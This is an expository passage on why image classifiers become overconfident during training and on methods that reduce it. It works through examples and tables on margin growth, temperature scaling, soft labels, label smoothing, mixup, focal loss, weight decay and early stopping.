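Pictures don't all reach the second row at the same time, so the stages overlap in a real run. *Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026), a paper on an alternative way to train classifiers, includes ordinary training on CIFAR-10 for comparison. In that comparison, ordinary training reached its best validation loss and ECE early and then got worse on both, and confidence was already extreme by the time accuracy peaked.

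To see how the last stage can hurt, suppose that every picture produces the logits 3, 1 and −1, with the categories in whatever order the network ranks them. On the training set, the first-ranked category is always right. On the test set, it is right for 73% of the pictures, and the second-ranked category is right for the other 27%. Doubling the weights in the last layer then doubles all the logits:

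| | Before doubling | After doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss when the first-ranked category is right | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Log loss when the second-ranked category is right | 2.14 | 4.02 |
| Mean training loss (100% right) | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| Mean test loss (73% right) | 0.68 | 1.10 |
| Test accuracy | 73% | 73% |
| Confidence | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The change lowers the training loss, so gradient descent moves the weights in that direction. But the test loss rises from 0.68 to 1.10, because the change adds almost 2 to the loss on each wrong answer and subtracts only about 0.12 from the loss on each right answer. Confidence exceeded test accuracy by 14 percentage points before the change and exceeds it by 25 afterwards.

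In this example, doubling the logits would lower the test loss if fewer than about 6% of the test answers were wrong. Whether larger margins help or hurt therefore depends on the network's accuracy on new pictures, which the training loss can't measure.

### Why the weights keep growing

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, worked out what happens if this last stage never ends. Their main theorem is about a linear classifier, which computes one weighted sum of the inputs and chooses between two categories by its sign. The training data must be linearly separable, meaning that some set of weights classifies every training example correctly. After t updates of gradient descent, with t large, three things hold:

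- The weights grow without bound, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of t.
- The direction of the weights, meaning their proportions to one another, settles. It approaches the maximum-margin separator, the boundary that lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples.
- The training loss falls roughly in proportion to 1/t.

Once the weights classify every example correctly, scaling them all up always lowers the loss, so they never converge to finite values. Their growth slows because each update is proportional to the remaining loss, which shrinks exponentially as the margins grow. Their direction settles because the examples with the smallest margins soon account for nearly all of the remaining loss and therefore mainly determine the updates.

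A case with two weights and two training examples is simple enough to solve exactly. Suppose the first example's margin equals the first weight, and the second example's margin is twice the second weight. For the loss, take exp(−margin), which is almost the same as log loss when the margin is large. If both weights start at zero and the steps are very small, the weights at time t are log(1 + t) and ½ log(1 + 4t):

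| Time | First weight | Second weight | Second ÷ first | Total loss | Confidence on first example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.40 | 1.86 | 0.77 | 0.12 | 0.917 |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 4.15 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 7.60 | 0.55 | 0.000001 | 0.999999 |

The ratio of the weights approaches 0.5, where the two margins would be equal, but is still noticeably above that value when the loss is almost zero. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, similarly describes late training as mostly lengthening the weight vector while slowly rotating it.

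Accuracy on new data can improve after the training error reaches zero because only the direction of the weights decides the category, and that direction is still slowly rotating. Soudry and colleagues point out that continuing to train can therefore be worthwhile even if the validation loss rises. The validation loss can rise because the negative margin of a misclassified new example also grows in size with the logarithm of t, and the loss on that example grows at about the same rate.

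Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to more than two categories and, under restrictive conditions, to training one layer of a deep network, but not to training all the layers together. They note that other optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into weight updates, can lead to a different direction. The weights also stop growing at a finite size if training penalises large weights, or if no weights can classify all the examples correctly, as when two identical blurry photographs have different labels.

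Growing margins also don't have to harm calibration. A network that is right on 99.9% of new pictures should have an average confidence of 0.999. According to *No Free Efficiency* (2026), a paper on the side effects of more efficient training, the theorem gives an intuition for extreme confidence but does not by itself imply poorer calibration. Calibration gets worse when predictions are already overconfident and their accuracy doesn't improve as the margins grow.

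### Guo and colleagues' comparison of old and new networks

The idea that training trades good probabilities for accuracy comes largely from Guo and colleagues. A study from 2005 had found that neural networks usually gave well-calibrated probabilities when choosing between two categories. Guo and colleagues compared LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, with a 110-layer ResNet, a design from 2016 with shortcuts that carry values past some of the layers:

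| Data | Network | Error rate | ECE | Test log loss | Test log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 15.6% | 3.0% | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet | 6.2% | 4.6% | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet | 44.9% | 4.9% | 1.66 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet | 27.8% | 16.5% | 1.50 | 1.04 |

The ResNet made far fewer errors than LeNet but had a higher ECE on both data sets. Since confidence can't exceed 1, a network that is overconfident at every confidence level can't have an ECE above its error rate. On CIFAR-100, the ResNet's ECE was 59% of that maximum and LeNet's was 11%.

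Even before temperature scaling, the ResNet still had a lower log loss than LeNet, so its probabilities were more useful overall. Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's loss on CIFAR-100 by 30% and left LeNet's almost unchanged. Much of the error in the ResNet's probabilities therefore came from the overall size of its logits, as we would expect from the growth of margins.

Guo and colleagues then changed one feature of a network at a time, including batch normalisation and weight decay. Batch normalisation rescales the values inside a network according to their average and spread in the current batch of pictures, which makes deep networks easier to train. Weight decay penalises large weights during training.

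| Change | Network | Error rate | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| More layers | ResNet with 64 filters per layer | generally fell | rose |
| More filters per layer | 14-layer ResNet | generally fell | rose |
| Batch normalisation | 6-layer convolutional network | fell slightly | rose |
| More weight decay | 110-layer ResNet | fell, then rose | fell |

A filter is a small set of weights that a convolutional network applies at every position in the picture. The first three tests used changes that had helped make networks more accurate, and each change made calibration worse. In the weight decay test, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well past the setting with the best accuracy, so the most accurate setting had too little weight decay for the best calibration. The most accurate ImageNet networks of 2015 used about a tenth as much weight decay as earlier ones.

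The researchers also followed one training run on CIFAR-100, using a 110-layer ResNet that skipped layers at random during training. At epoch 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), they cut the step size to a tenth, and test error and test loss immediately dropped. For the rest of the run, test loss climbed while test error fell from 29% to 27%. The temperature that would best correct the network's confidence rose throughout training.

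If training had only made the logits larger, the error would have stayed at 29%. It fell to 27%, so the order of the logits was still improving on some test pictures. This resembles the theorem for linear classifiers, in which the weights change direction slowly while they grow. Guo and colleagues conclude that the network learned to classify better "at the expense of well-modeled probabilities".

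"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" describes large capacity and a lack of regularisation (weight decay and other restraints on the weights) as closely related to miscalibration, but states that it can't claim causality. Other explanations are possible. For example, a larger network usually fits its training data sooner, so it may spend more of the run widening the gap between the correct class's score and the others. If so, stopping a larger and a smaller network at the same training loss might remove part of the difference in their calibration.

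Good calibration on the training data doesn't show that a network will be well calibrated on new data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that deep networks are typically calibrated on their training data, whether or not they have enough weights to fit all of it. A network that classifies every training picture correctly with a confidence near 1 is almost perfectly calibrated on those pictures. If it is equally confident on new pictures but classifies only 73% of them correctly, it is overconfident by about 27 percentage points.

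### Newer image networks

Accuracy and calibration can improve together. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) compared 180 models from 16 families. On ImageNet, several of the newest families were both more accurate and better calibrated than the networks of 2017. Two of the best calibrated, the Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer, do not rely on convolutions. The Vision Transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them with a design originally made for language, while MLP-Mixer is built from simple fully connected layers. Both were still better calibrated after temperature scaling, so their advantage did not come only from the overall size of their logits.

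The older pattern still appeared within most families, where larger models had lower error and slightly higher ECE. But size couldn't explain the differences between families. At any given accuracy, the Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT, a family of large ResNets, and changing the size of a BiT model did not close the gap.

Most of these models are pretrained on a large general collection before they are trained on the final task. Minderer and colleagues compared BiT models pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million pictures. More pictures improved accuracy but had no consistent effect on calibration. For the smaller model they report, the ECE after temperature scaling was 1.85%, 1.82% and 1.85%. Training for longer on the same number of pictures made the models more accurate but less well calibrated, as in Guo and colleagues' training run.

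They suggest that the network's design is a major influence, and speculate that leaving out convolutions helps. This is still a guess, because the model families also differ in how they were trained.

The small differences within families depend partly on how ECE is estimated. Chance inflates ECE more when there are few pictures per bin, and more for less accurate models. After temperature scaling, ECE changed almost linearly with error among the BiT models, but whether it rose or fell depended on the number of bins. These effects can't account for the 12-point difference between LeNet and the ResNet on CIFAR-100, but they are a reason to be cautious about trends of a fraction of a point.

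Minderer and colleagues also asked which model an engineer should prefer when one is more accurate and another is better calibrated. They compared two BiT models in a system that can decline to answer for a fixed penalty. The more accurate model had an error rate 8 percentage points lower and an ECE 0.9 points higher. It incurred a lower total penalty unless the system declined to classify more than about 70% of the pictures. The difference in accuracy was so much larger than the difference in calibration that accuracy was bound to matter more, but they found the same result in the other model families they tested.

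*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) extended the comparison to more recent large pretrained models, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT. On ImageNet, models with lower error again tended to have higher ECE, but the newer ones were mostly underconfident, so a high ECE no longer implies overconfidence. One possible reason for the underconfidence is that current training recipes often include techniques that reduce confidence.

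### Overconfidence with plenty of data

Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that a network can be overconfident without excess capacity. The large Vision Transformers suggest that high capacity doesn't have to produce severe overconfidence. Many researchers blame overconfidence on excess capacity because a network with enough weights to memorise its training data can enlarge every margin.

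Logistic regression, which uses a single weighted sum, can be overconfident even under conditions that should favour it. In one analysis, the true probabilities follow exactly the formula that the classifier uses, and the number of training examples, n, is much larger than the number of weights, d. No setting of the weights fits all the labels, so the margins can't grow without limit. As n and d both become large at a fixed ratio, the classifier is still overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1. When d/n is small, the overconfidence is roughly proportional to d/n.

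The cause is that the classifier has to estimate its weights from a limited number of noisy labels. Two kinds of error matter: the estimated weights can point in slightly the wrong direction, and they can be too large. Suppose the true weights have length 1 and the classifier gives an input a probability of 0.9. Bai and colleagues' formula for normally distributed inputs gives these results:

| Estimated weights | Stated probability | True probability, on average |
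|---|---|---|
| Right direction, right length | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wrong direction by 26 degrees, right length | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Wrong direction by 26 degrees, 20% too long | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The second row is less obvious. An input gets a high score partly because it matches the true weights and partly because it matches the errors in the estimated weights. Only the match with the true weights helps predict the label, so the true probability is closer to one half than the probability calculated from the score.

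Bai and colleagues simulated a classifier with 100 weights, trained on between 400 and 10,000 examples. It was overconfident every time, and more so with fewer examples. They also trained a version for several categories on 25,000 pictures from the first five categories of CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values per picture. This version was overconfident on the real labels and even more so on artificial labels drawn from a model of the same form, so a mismatch between the model and the data can't fully explain the overconfidence.

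The proof assumes normally distributed inputs, no penalty on large weights, and a number of weights that grows along with the data. If the number of weights stays fixed as the data grows, classical statistics predicts that the error is about equally likely to go in either direction. Bai and colleagues add that overconfidence isn't inevitable. They constructed a different formula for turning sums into probabilities that made the classifier slightly underconfident, though only for probabilities between 0.50 and 0.51 in their simulation.

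The result rules out excess capacity as the only cause, but capacity may still contribute. An error proportional to d/n grows when a classifier has more weights for the same amount of data, and Guo and colleagues observed the same trend in deep networks.

### Calibration measured throughout training

Most of these studies compare networks after training. *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (Morosini, Gjika and colleagues, 2026) instead measured calibration throughout training. Its main experiments used a small network with two hidden layers of 200 units, trained on CIFAR-10 with several optimisers and four step sizes for each.

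Along with ECE, they tracked sharpness, which measures how strongly the loss curves as the weights change. When sharpness is high, a modest step can overshoot and increase the loss. Training ECE and sharpness both started low, rose to a peak at about the same time and then fell. The two had an average correlation over a run of between 0.63 and 0.92, depending on the optimiser.

Two quantities that rise and fall together will correlate whether or not they are connected, so the correlation alone is weak evidence. Morosini and colleagues also offer a mathematical link through the margins. Once every training picture has a positive margin, accuracy is 100% in every bin, and the training ECE is simply 1 minus the mean confidence. They prove that it then lies within these limits:

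Q ÷ K ≤ training ECE ≤ (K − 1) × Q

Here K is the number of categories and Q is the average of exp(−margin) over the training pictures. If every picture has the logits 3, 1 and −1, the margin is 2 and Q is 0.135. The ECE must then be between 0.045 and 0.271, and its actual value is 0.133. Doubling the logits reduces both Q and the ECE to 0.018.

The same Q limits sharpness if the logits don't respond too strongly to changes in the weights. With two categories, the curvature of the log loss with respect to the margin is p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the labelled category. This curvature is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.02 when p is 0.98, so large margins both raise confidence and flatten the loss.

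The theory is much less informative about test data. A misclassified picture has a negative margin, so exp(−margin) is above 1. In the example with 73% test accuracy, Q is about 2.1 before the logits double and 14.8 afterwards. The upper limit on ECE is therefore above 4, although ECE cannot exceed 1. Morosini and colleagues acknowledge that the limit can be this loose. They say test ECE rises for the same reason as in the doubling example, because some test pictures stay misclassified and the network becomes more confident in the wrong answers.

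The clearest case was Muon, an optimiser that rescales each update so that all directions contribute about equally. It produced unusually large training margins. In the small network, training ECE dropped to nearly zero while test ECE remained high, which the researchers describe as severe overconfidence. The correlation between test ECE and sharpness was 0.96 for ordinary gradient descent. For Muon it was −0.10, with so much variation between step sizes that it could easily be zero.

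Muon stood out less in a second experiment, with a 20-layer ResNet. SGD is gradient descent on small batches, AdamW adapts the step size for each weight, and SAM looks for weights whose loss stays low when they change slightly:

| Optimiser | Training accuracy | Training ECE | Test accuracy | Test ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 100.0% | 0.000 | 75.2% | 0.081 |
| AdamW | 100.0% | 0.000 | 80.7% | 0.061 |
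| Muon | 99.5% | 0.003 | 80.3% | 0.065 |
| SAM | 100.0% | 0.006 | 85.0% | 0.020 |

In this experiment, Muon's test ECE was close to AdamW's and below SGD's. All four optimisers had almost perfect training calibration, but their test ECEs differed by a factor of four. SAM was the most accurate and the best calibrated on test data, despite having the highest training ECE. The test results come from the point in each run with the best validation performance, so they may miss overconfidence that developed later.

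Morosini and colleagues also replaced log loss with squared error, applied directly to the logits with a target of 1 for the labelled category and 0 for the rest. (The Brier score instead applies squared error to the probabilities.) This loss is smallest when the logits equal their targets, so the margins stop growing at 1. With ten categories, softmax turns these ideal logits into a confidence of e ÷ (e + 9), or 0.23, even when the network is always right. As this predicts, the networks were severely underconfident. Log loss therefore causes the endless growth of confidence, and a network trained with a different loss can be underconfident instead.

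These experiments used small networks and small images, partly because calculating sharpness takes a lot of computation. Morosini and colleagues used the theory to design a margin-based training objective, one of several methods meant to reduce overconfidence.

### Which errors remain as accuracy rises

The doubling example treats all wrong answers alike, but the errors of an accurate network are not a random sample of pictures. Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, used the human labels in CIFAR-10H to find out which pictures networks still get wrong. They score each picture as follows:

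label uncertainty = 1 − (share of people who chose the data set's label) + (largest share for any other label)

The score is 0 if everyone agrees with the data set's label and 2 if everyone agrees on a different one. A picture that 70% of people call a cat and 30% call a dog has a score of 0.6 if its label is "cat" and 1.4 if its label is "dog". The score can therefore be high because a picture is ambiguous or because its label is wrong. More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures have a score below 0.1.

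Zhang and Evans trained networks of several designs and saved copies at different points in training. As accuracy rose, so did the average label uncertainty of the misclassified pictures. This happened in both ordinary training and adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered pictures to make a network harder to fool. Among leading networks designed to resist such alterations, the misclassified pictures had an average uncertainty score between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set.

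This fits the stages of training. The network tends to get pictures that are clear to people right first, so ambiguous pictures make up a growing share of its errors. But an average score of 0.2 is still low. If a photograph with a 70/30 split scores 0.6, at most a third of the misclassified pictures could score that high or higher. Most of them were therefore fairly clear to people, so human disagreement can't justify a confident wrong answer on those.

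Errors are nevertheless much more common among the most uncertain pictures. Zhang and Evans took one adversarially trained network and set aside the 2% of test pictures with scores above 0.7. Accuracy on the rest rose from 89.7% to 90.3%. The network was therefore wrong on roughly 40% of the pictures set aside, about four times its overall error rate, but those pictures accounted for only about 8% of its errors.

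## Training methods that reduce overconfidence

Ordinary training raises confidence because the target gives one category a probability of 1, and log loss keeps falling as the margin grows, long after the network ranks that category first. Engineers can reduce overconfidence by changing the target, the loss or the weights. Each change can affect accuracy and calibration differently, so each method needs separate results for the two.

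### Soft labels from people

A soft label spreads the target over several categories. If 70% of people call a picture a cat and 30% call it a dog, the target becomes (0.7, 0.3, 0) instead of (1, 0, 0). Training then no longer pushes the model's confidence on that picture towards 1.

Peterson and colleagues ran the first large test of this idea, using the human labels in CIFAR-10H. They trained eight network designs on the annotator distributions, and trained the same designs on the ordinary single labels for comparison. Each network had only 9,000 training pictures, which explains its modest accuracy. The test sets ranged from other CIFAR-10 pictures to ImageNet-Far, a collection in which a zebra counts as a horse and an ibex as a deer. These are the averages over the eight designs:

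| Test pictures | Accuracy, single labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Log loss, single labels | Log loss, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| ImageNet-Far | 49.4% | 51.4% | 2.9 | 1.8 |

Accuracy rose for every design on every test set, but log loss improved far more. The networks trained on soft labels were much less confident when wrong and only slightly less confident when right.

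Soft labels can also help by correcting wrong labels, such as when the data set calls a picture a dog but 48 of 51 people call it a cat. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the effect of these corrections from the effect of capturing people's uncertainty. They recruited 480 people to relabel part of MNIST and part of the set of ambiguous digits that Mukhoti and colleagues had generated. For each of the ten digits, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure", and each picture received about six sets of answers.

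The researchers then trained networks on the original labels, on the new majority labels and on the new soft labels. The majority labels contain the corrections but not the disagreement, so the step from majority to soft labels measures the benefit of the disagreement alone. The table gives the results for LeNet, the most capable of their three networks, judged by the new human labels:

| Digits | Training target | Accuracy when people agreed | Accuracy when people disagreed | KL divergence when people disagreed |
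|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | original | 93.9% | 73.9% | 2.21 |
| MNIST | new majority | 93.5% | 73.7% | 1.66 |
| MNIST | new soft labels | 95.2% | 76.6% | 0.67 |
| Ambiguous | original | 77.7% | 56.3% | 1.61 |
| Ambiguous | new majority | 92.5% | 60.7% | 0.91 |
| Ambiguous | new soft labels | 96.5% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

KL divergence is the log loss against the human shares minus the lowest loss any prediction could have, so it is zero for a perfect match. If people split 70/30 between two categories and the network gives the majority category 0.99, the log loss is 1.39 and the lowest possible loss is 0.61, so the divergence is 0.78.

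On MNIST, relabelling changed the top label of only about 3% of the pictures and did not improve LeNet's accuracy. Soft labels raised accuracy on the disputed pictures by about three points, which was statistically significant. On the ambiguous digits, relabelling changed about a third of the top labels and accounted for most of the gain on pictures that people agreed about. This comparison isolates the effect of changing the top label less well than the MNIST one, because the original targets were probabilities generated by a network, so switching to majority labels also changed the softness of the targets.

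The effect on uncertainty is larger. With the top category held constant, soft labels cut the divergence on disputed MNIST pictures from 1.66 to 0.67, while it stayed at about 0.18 on pictures people agreed about. The network became less confident about the disputed pictures in particular, which a single temperature can't achieve. Pavlovic and colleagues also conclude that about six careful answers per picture are enough, compared with the 51 in CIFAR-10H. They used small networks and simple digits, and caution that other kinds of data may behave differently.

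Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2025), in *Soft-Label Training Preserves Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested the method on text as well as images. (The title uses "epistemic" for disagreement between people, which most researchers would call aleatoric.) They took fixed features from large pretrained models and trained only a small classifier on top:

| Data | Accuracy, voted labels | Accuracy, soft labels | KL divergence, voted labels | KL divergence, soft labels |
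|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,103 CIFAR-10H pictures, chosen to include more disagreement | 78.5% | 78.1% | 0.596 | 0.406 |
| ChaosNLI sentence pairs | 51.8% | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.319 |
| Politeness of short texts | 52.0% | 52.0% | 0.430 | 0.361 |

The reduction in divergence was statistically significant on all three datasets, but the accuracy gain was significant only on ChaosNLI. Divergence fell by about 32% on the pictures and by 13% and 16% on the text collections. The average reduction is therefore about 20%, although the paper gives it as 32%. Soft labels also strengthened the correlation between the entropy of the network's output and that of the human labels, from 0.35 to 0.49 on the pictures and from 0.13 to 0.28 on ChaosNLI. These correlations are still modest, so even a network trained on human disagreement often fails to predict which new inputs people will disagree about.

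### Label smoothing

Most data sets have only one label per picture. Label smoothing makes soft targets from these labels without asking anyone else. It takes a small share of the probability, α, away from the label and spreads it evenly over all K categories:

smoothed target = (1 − α) × label + α ÷ K

With three categories and α = 0.1, label smoothing changes the label (1, 0, 0) to (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). Suppose the network's logits for cat, dog and truck are 6, 2 and −2, so its confidence in cat is 0.982. The gradient for the cat logit is the confidence minus the target. With the ordinary target it is −0.018, so the next update raises the logit further. With the smoothed target it is +0.048, so the update lowers the logit. The smoothed loss is lowest when the cat logit is log(0.933 ÷ 0.033), or about 3.3, above each of the others, whereas ordinary log loss keeps falling as this margin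 grows.

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, measured the effect on accuracy and calibration:

| Data and network | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, smoothed | ECE, ordinary | ECE, smoothed | ECE, temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 56-layer ResNet | 72.1% | 72.7% | 0.150 | 0.024 | 0.021 |
| ImageNet, Inception-v4 | 80.9% | 80.9% | 0.071 | 0.035 | 0.022 |

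For CIFAR-100, the accuracy is for α = 0.1 and the ECE is for α = 0.05. Smoothing hardly affected accuracy but removed most of the calibration error, though slightly less than temperature scaling did. In a third test, on English-to-German translation, smoothing reduced the ECE from 0.056 to 0.019 and improved the translations, but the log loss got worse. No choice of temperature made the log loss as low as it was without smoothing, so the lower ECE did not mean better probabilities overall.

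Label smoothing gives every picture with the same label the same target. If the classes are cat, dog and truck, a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurry one that 30% of people call a dog both get the target (0.933, 0.033, 0.033). The probability of cat is too low for the sharp photograph and too high for the blurry one, where the human shares are (0.7, 0.3, 0). The target also makes truck as likely as dog, although nobody calls the blurry animal a truck. Smoothing can correct the average confidence, but the targets contain no information about which pictures are ambiguous.

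Label smoothing can even remove information about how categories resemble one another. Müller and colleagues found that it pulls the last-layer values of each category into a tight cluster, equally far from the other categories, so a cat that looks like a dog ends up close to every other cat. They confirmed the loss with distillation, in which a small "student" network learns from the probabilities of a larger "teacher". A teacher trained on MNIST without smoothing had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student reached 0.74%. With smoothing, the teacher improved to 0.59% but the student worsened to 0.91%, evidently because the teacher's probabilities contained less information about how the digits resemble one another.

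A fixed amount of smoothing can also lower confidence too much. Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026), in *FedLAS*, split the ECE into overconfidence and underconfidence, and found that label smoothing reduced overconfidence but substantially increased underconfidence. Their method instead varies α from picture to picture, depending on how strongly each picture activates the network's last hidden layer. This lowered the average ECE over six tests from 3.8% to 3.2%, with almost the same accuracy, but raised the ECE in two of them. The method estimates difficulty from the network's own activity, without direct evidence of whether people would disagree about the picture.

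### Mixup and focal loss

Mixup changes the pictures as well as the targets. It blends two training pictures pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportion:

mixed picture = λ × first picture + (1 − λ) × second picture

mixed target = λ × first label + (1 − λ) × second label

Here λ is a random number between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each pair. Suppose a four-pixel cat has the values 1, 0, 0.5 and 0.5, and a four-pixel dog has 0, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. With λ = 0.7, the mixed picture is 0.7, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.5, and its target is (0.7, 0.3, 0). Ordinary training allows the network to be 99% confident almost everywhere between the two pictures. Mixup penalises that, because the target probability of cat falls gradually from the cat picture to the dog picture.

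*Calibration Meets Reality* (2025) credits Thulasidasan and colleagues with showing that mixup significantly improves calibration without any later correction. Peterson and colleagues note that mixup has also improved accuracy on new data and reduced memorisation. But they doubt that its targets capture how similar things look to people, since the formula blends a cat with a dog exactly as it blends a cat with a truck. Pavlovic and colleagues cite evidence that supports this doubt. When people label mixed pictures, their answers don't follow the mixing proportions.

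Focal loss leaves the target alone and reduces the weight of pictures that the network already classifies confidently. If p is the probability of the labelled category, the formula is

focal loss = (1 − p)^γ × (−log p)

where γ is a setting chosen by the engineer. With γ = 2, a picture at p = 0.5 keeps a quarter of its log loss, while one at p = 0.9 keeps only a hundredth. Training therefore gains very little from raising 0.9 to 0.99. The loss still reaches its minimum only at p = 1, so margins on consistently labelled pictures can keep growing, but much more slowly.

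Focal loss is also not a proper scoring rule. If 70% of similar pictures are labelled "cat" and the rest "dog", log loss is lowest when the predicted probability of "cat" is 0.70, but focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at about 0.58. This pull towards underconfidence can offset the overconfidence from overfitting, though not necessarily exactly. In the six tests that Bahavan and colleagues tabulate, focal loss reduced average ECE from 7.8% to 4.0%, while average accuracy fell from 78.7% to 78.3%.

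### Weight decay and margins

Weight decay limits confidence through the size of the weights. It adds a penalty to the loss, proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so that each update also shrinks every weight slightly. Take a classifier with a single weight, w, where w is also the margin on every training picture. With two categories, the total to minimise is

log(1 + exp(−w)) + (c ÷ 2) × w²

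where c is the strength of the penalty. Without the penalty, w grows forever. With c = 0.001 it stops at 5.2, for a confidence of 0.995, and with c = 0.01 it stops at 3.4, for a confidence of 0.97.

In Guo and colleagues' tests, calibration kept improving as weight decay increased well beyond the setting with the best accuracy. Berta and colleagues give a mathematical reason why the two settings can differ. They consider two categories whose inputs follow normal distributions of the same shape, and a classifier that uses one weighted sum. The direction of the weight vector determines how well the classifier separates the categories. Good calibration also requires the right vector length, which increases as the direction improves. Weight decay affects both direction and length, and they show that the strength that gives the best separation is generally not the one that gives the best calibration.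 In this simple case, temperature scaling can correct the length afterwards and remove all the calibration error.

Other methods act on the margins directly. Margin-based label smoothing, which Bahavan and colleagues also tested, penalises the gap between the highest logit and another logit only when the gap exceeds a limit, such as 6. Below the limit, only the ordinary log loss applies.

CalMO, the training objective that Morosini and colleagues designed, starts from a different problem. A network can have a large margin on a training picture and a small or negative one on a nearly identical picture, so large training margins do not guarantee good results on new data. CalMO therefore adds two penalties:

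loss = log loss + 0.5 × D + 0.01 × S²

D is the KL divergence between the probabilities for the original picture and those for an altered copy. To make the copy, the program searches for the alteration that raises the loss the most without changing any pixel by more than about 3% of the brightness range. S is how steeply the margin changes as the pixels change. Together the penalties favour margins that stay large for pictures close to each training picture.

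The researchers tested CalMO on CIFAR-10 with a 20-layer ResNet and four optimisers, and also tried each penalty alone:

| Optimiser | Accuracy, log loss | Accuracy, CalMO | ECE, log loss | ECE, CalMO | Lowest ECE with one penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 75.2% | 80.1% | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.053 (S) |
| AdamW | 80.7% | 83.2% | 0.061 | 0.045 | 0.039 (D) |
| Muon | 80.3% | 81.7% | 0.065 | 0.019 | 0.046 (S) |
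| SAM | 85.0% | 85.2% | 0.020 | 0.017 | 0.016 (S) |

CalMO reduced the ECE with every optimiser without lowering accuracy. But the full objective was the best version only for Muon, the optimiser that had produced unusually large training margins. For SAM, the improvement was smaller than the variation between runs. SAM with ordinary log loss was about as well calibrated as Muon with CalMO, and more accurate. CalMO needs extra computation at every step to find the altered pictures. All these networks were far below the 95% accuracy that Berta and colleagues reached on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, so the gains might be smaller with a stronger training recipe.

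### Early stopping

Early stopping can limit overconfidence without changing the loss function. An engineer measures the log loss on the validation set after each epoch and keeps the weights from the epoch where it was lowest. But the network may still be learning to separate the categories after that epoch. In the training run that Guo and colleagues followed, the error rate kept falling while the test loss rose.

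A simple example with two categories shows the conflict. Suppose that a network has the same confidence on every validation picture, and that temperature scaling sets this confidence equal to the accuracy:

| Epoch | Accuracy | Confidence | Log loss | Log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 80% | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 84% | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.44 |

Ordinary early stopping keeps the model from epoch 50, because its log loss is 0.51, compared with 0.59 at epoch 100. But the confidence at epoch 100 is easy to correct, and after the correction, the model from epoch 100 has better accuracy and log loss than the one from epoch 50.

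Berta and colleagues propose training the network to separate the classes first and calibrating it afterwards. After every epoch, they fit a temperature on the validation set and record the log loss that remains. This remaining loss estimates the refinement error, the part of the loss that no adjustment of the probabilities can remove. They keep the model from the epoch where it is lowest and use that epoch's temperature for new predictions. Fitting a temperature is fast enough to repeat after every epoch.

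They trained two networks ten times each on three image collections, for 300 epochs. The results below all include temperature scaling at the end, so the only difference is how the researchers chose the epoch:

| Data and network | Epoch chosen by | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | log loss | 94.6% | 0.006 | 0.161 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | log loss after scaling | 95.1% | 0.007 | 0.154 |
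| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | log loss | 73.2% | 0.019 | 1.015 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | log loss after scaling | 73.0% | 0.016 | 0.983 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | log loss | 78.4% | 0.020 | 0.798 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | log loss after scaling | 78.5% | 0.016 | 0.771 |

The new rule lowered the log loss by 3 to 4% in these cases. Accuracy improved on CIFAR-10 and hardly changed on CIFAR-100. The two rules did equally well on the third collection, photographs of house numbers. Choosing the epoch with the best accuracy gave almost the same results on CIFAR-10 but a higher log loss on CIFAR-100.

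The rule was also tested on 196 tabular data sets. It usually helped on those with at least 10,000 examples, but the results on smaller ones were noisy. With few validation examples, an epoch can score well by chance.

### Ensembles

An ensemble averages the probabilities of several networks, usually ones that differ only in their random starting weights. Kalampalikis, Olmos and Valera (2026) note in *Calibration in One Go* that training typically has many equally good solutions, and different starting weights can lead to different ones.

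These solutions agree on inputs for which the training data largely determine the prediction. Suppose every cat in the training data has both pointed ears and a short snout. One network may rely mostly on the ears and another mostly on the snout, and both will classify every training cat correctly. They will also agree on a new cat whose whole head is visible. If a hat covers the ears, only the second network can still use its main feature, and the two may disagree. Networks therefore disagree more on inputs that show only some of the features that appeared together in training.

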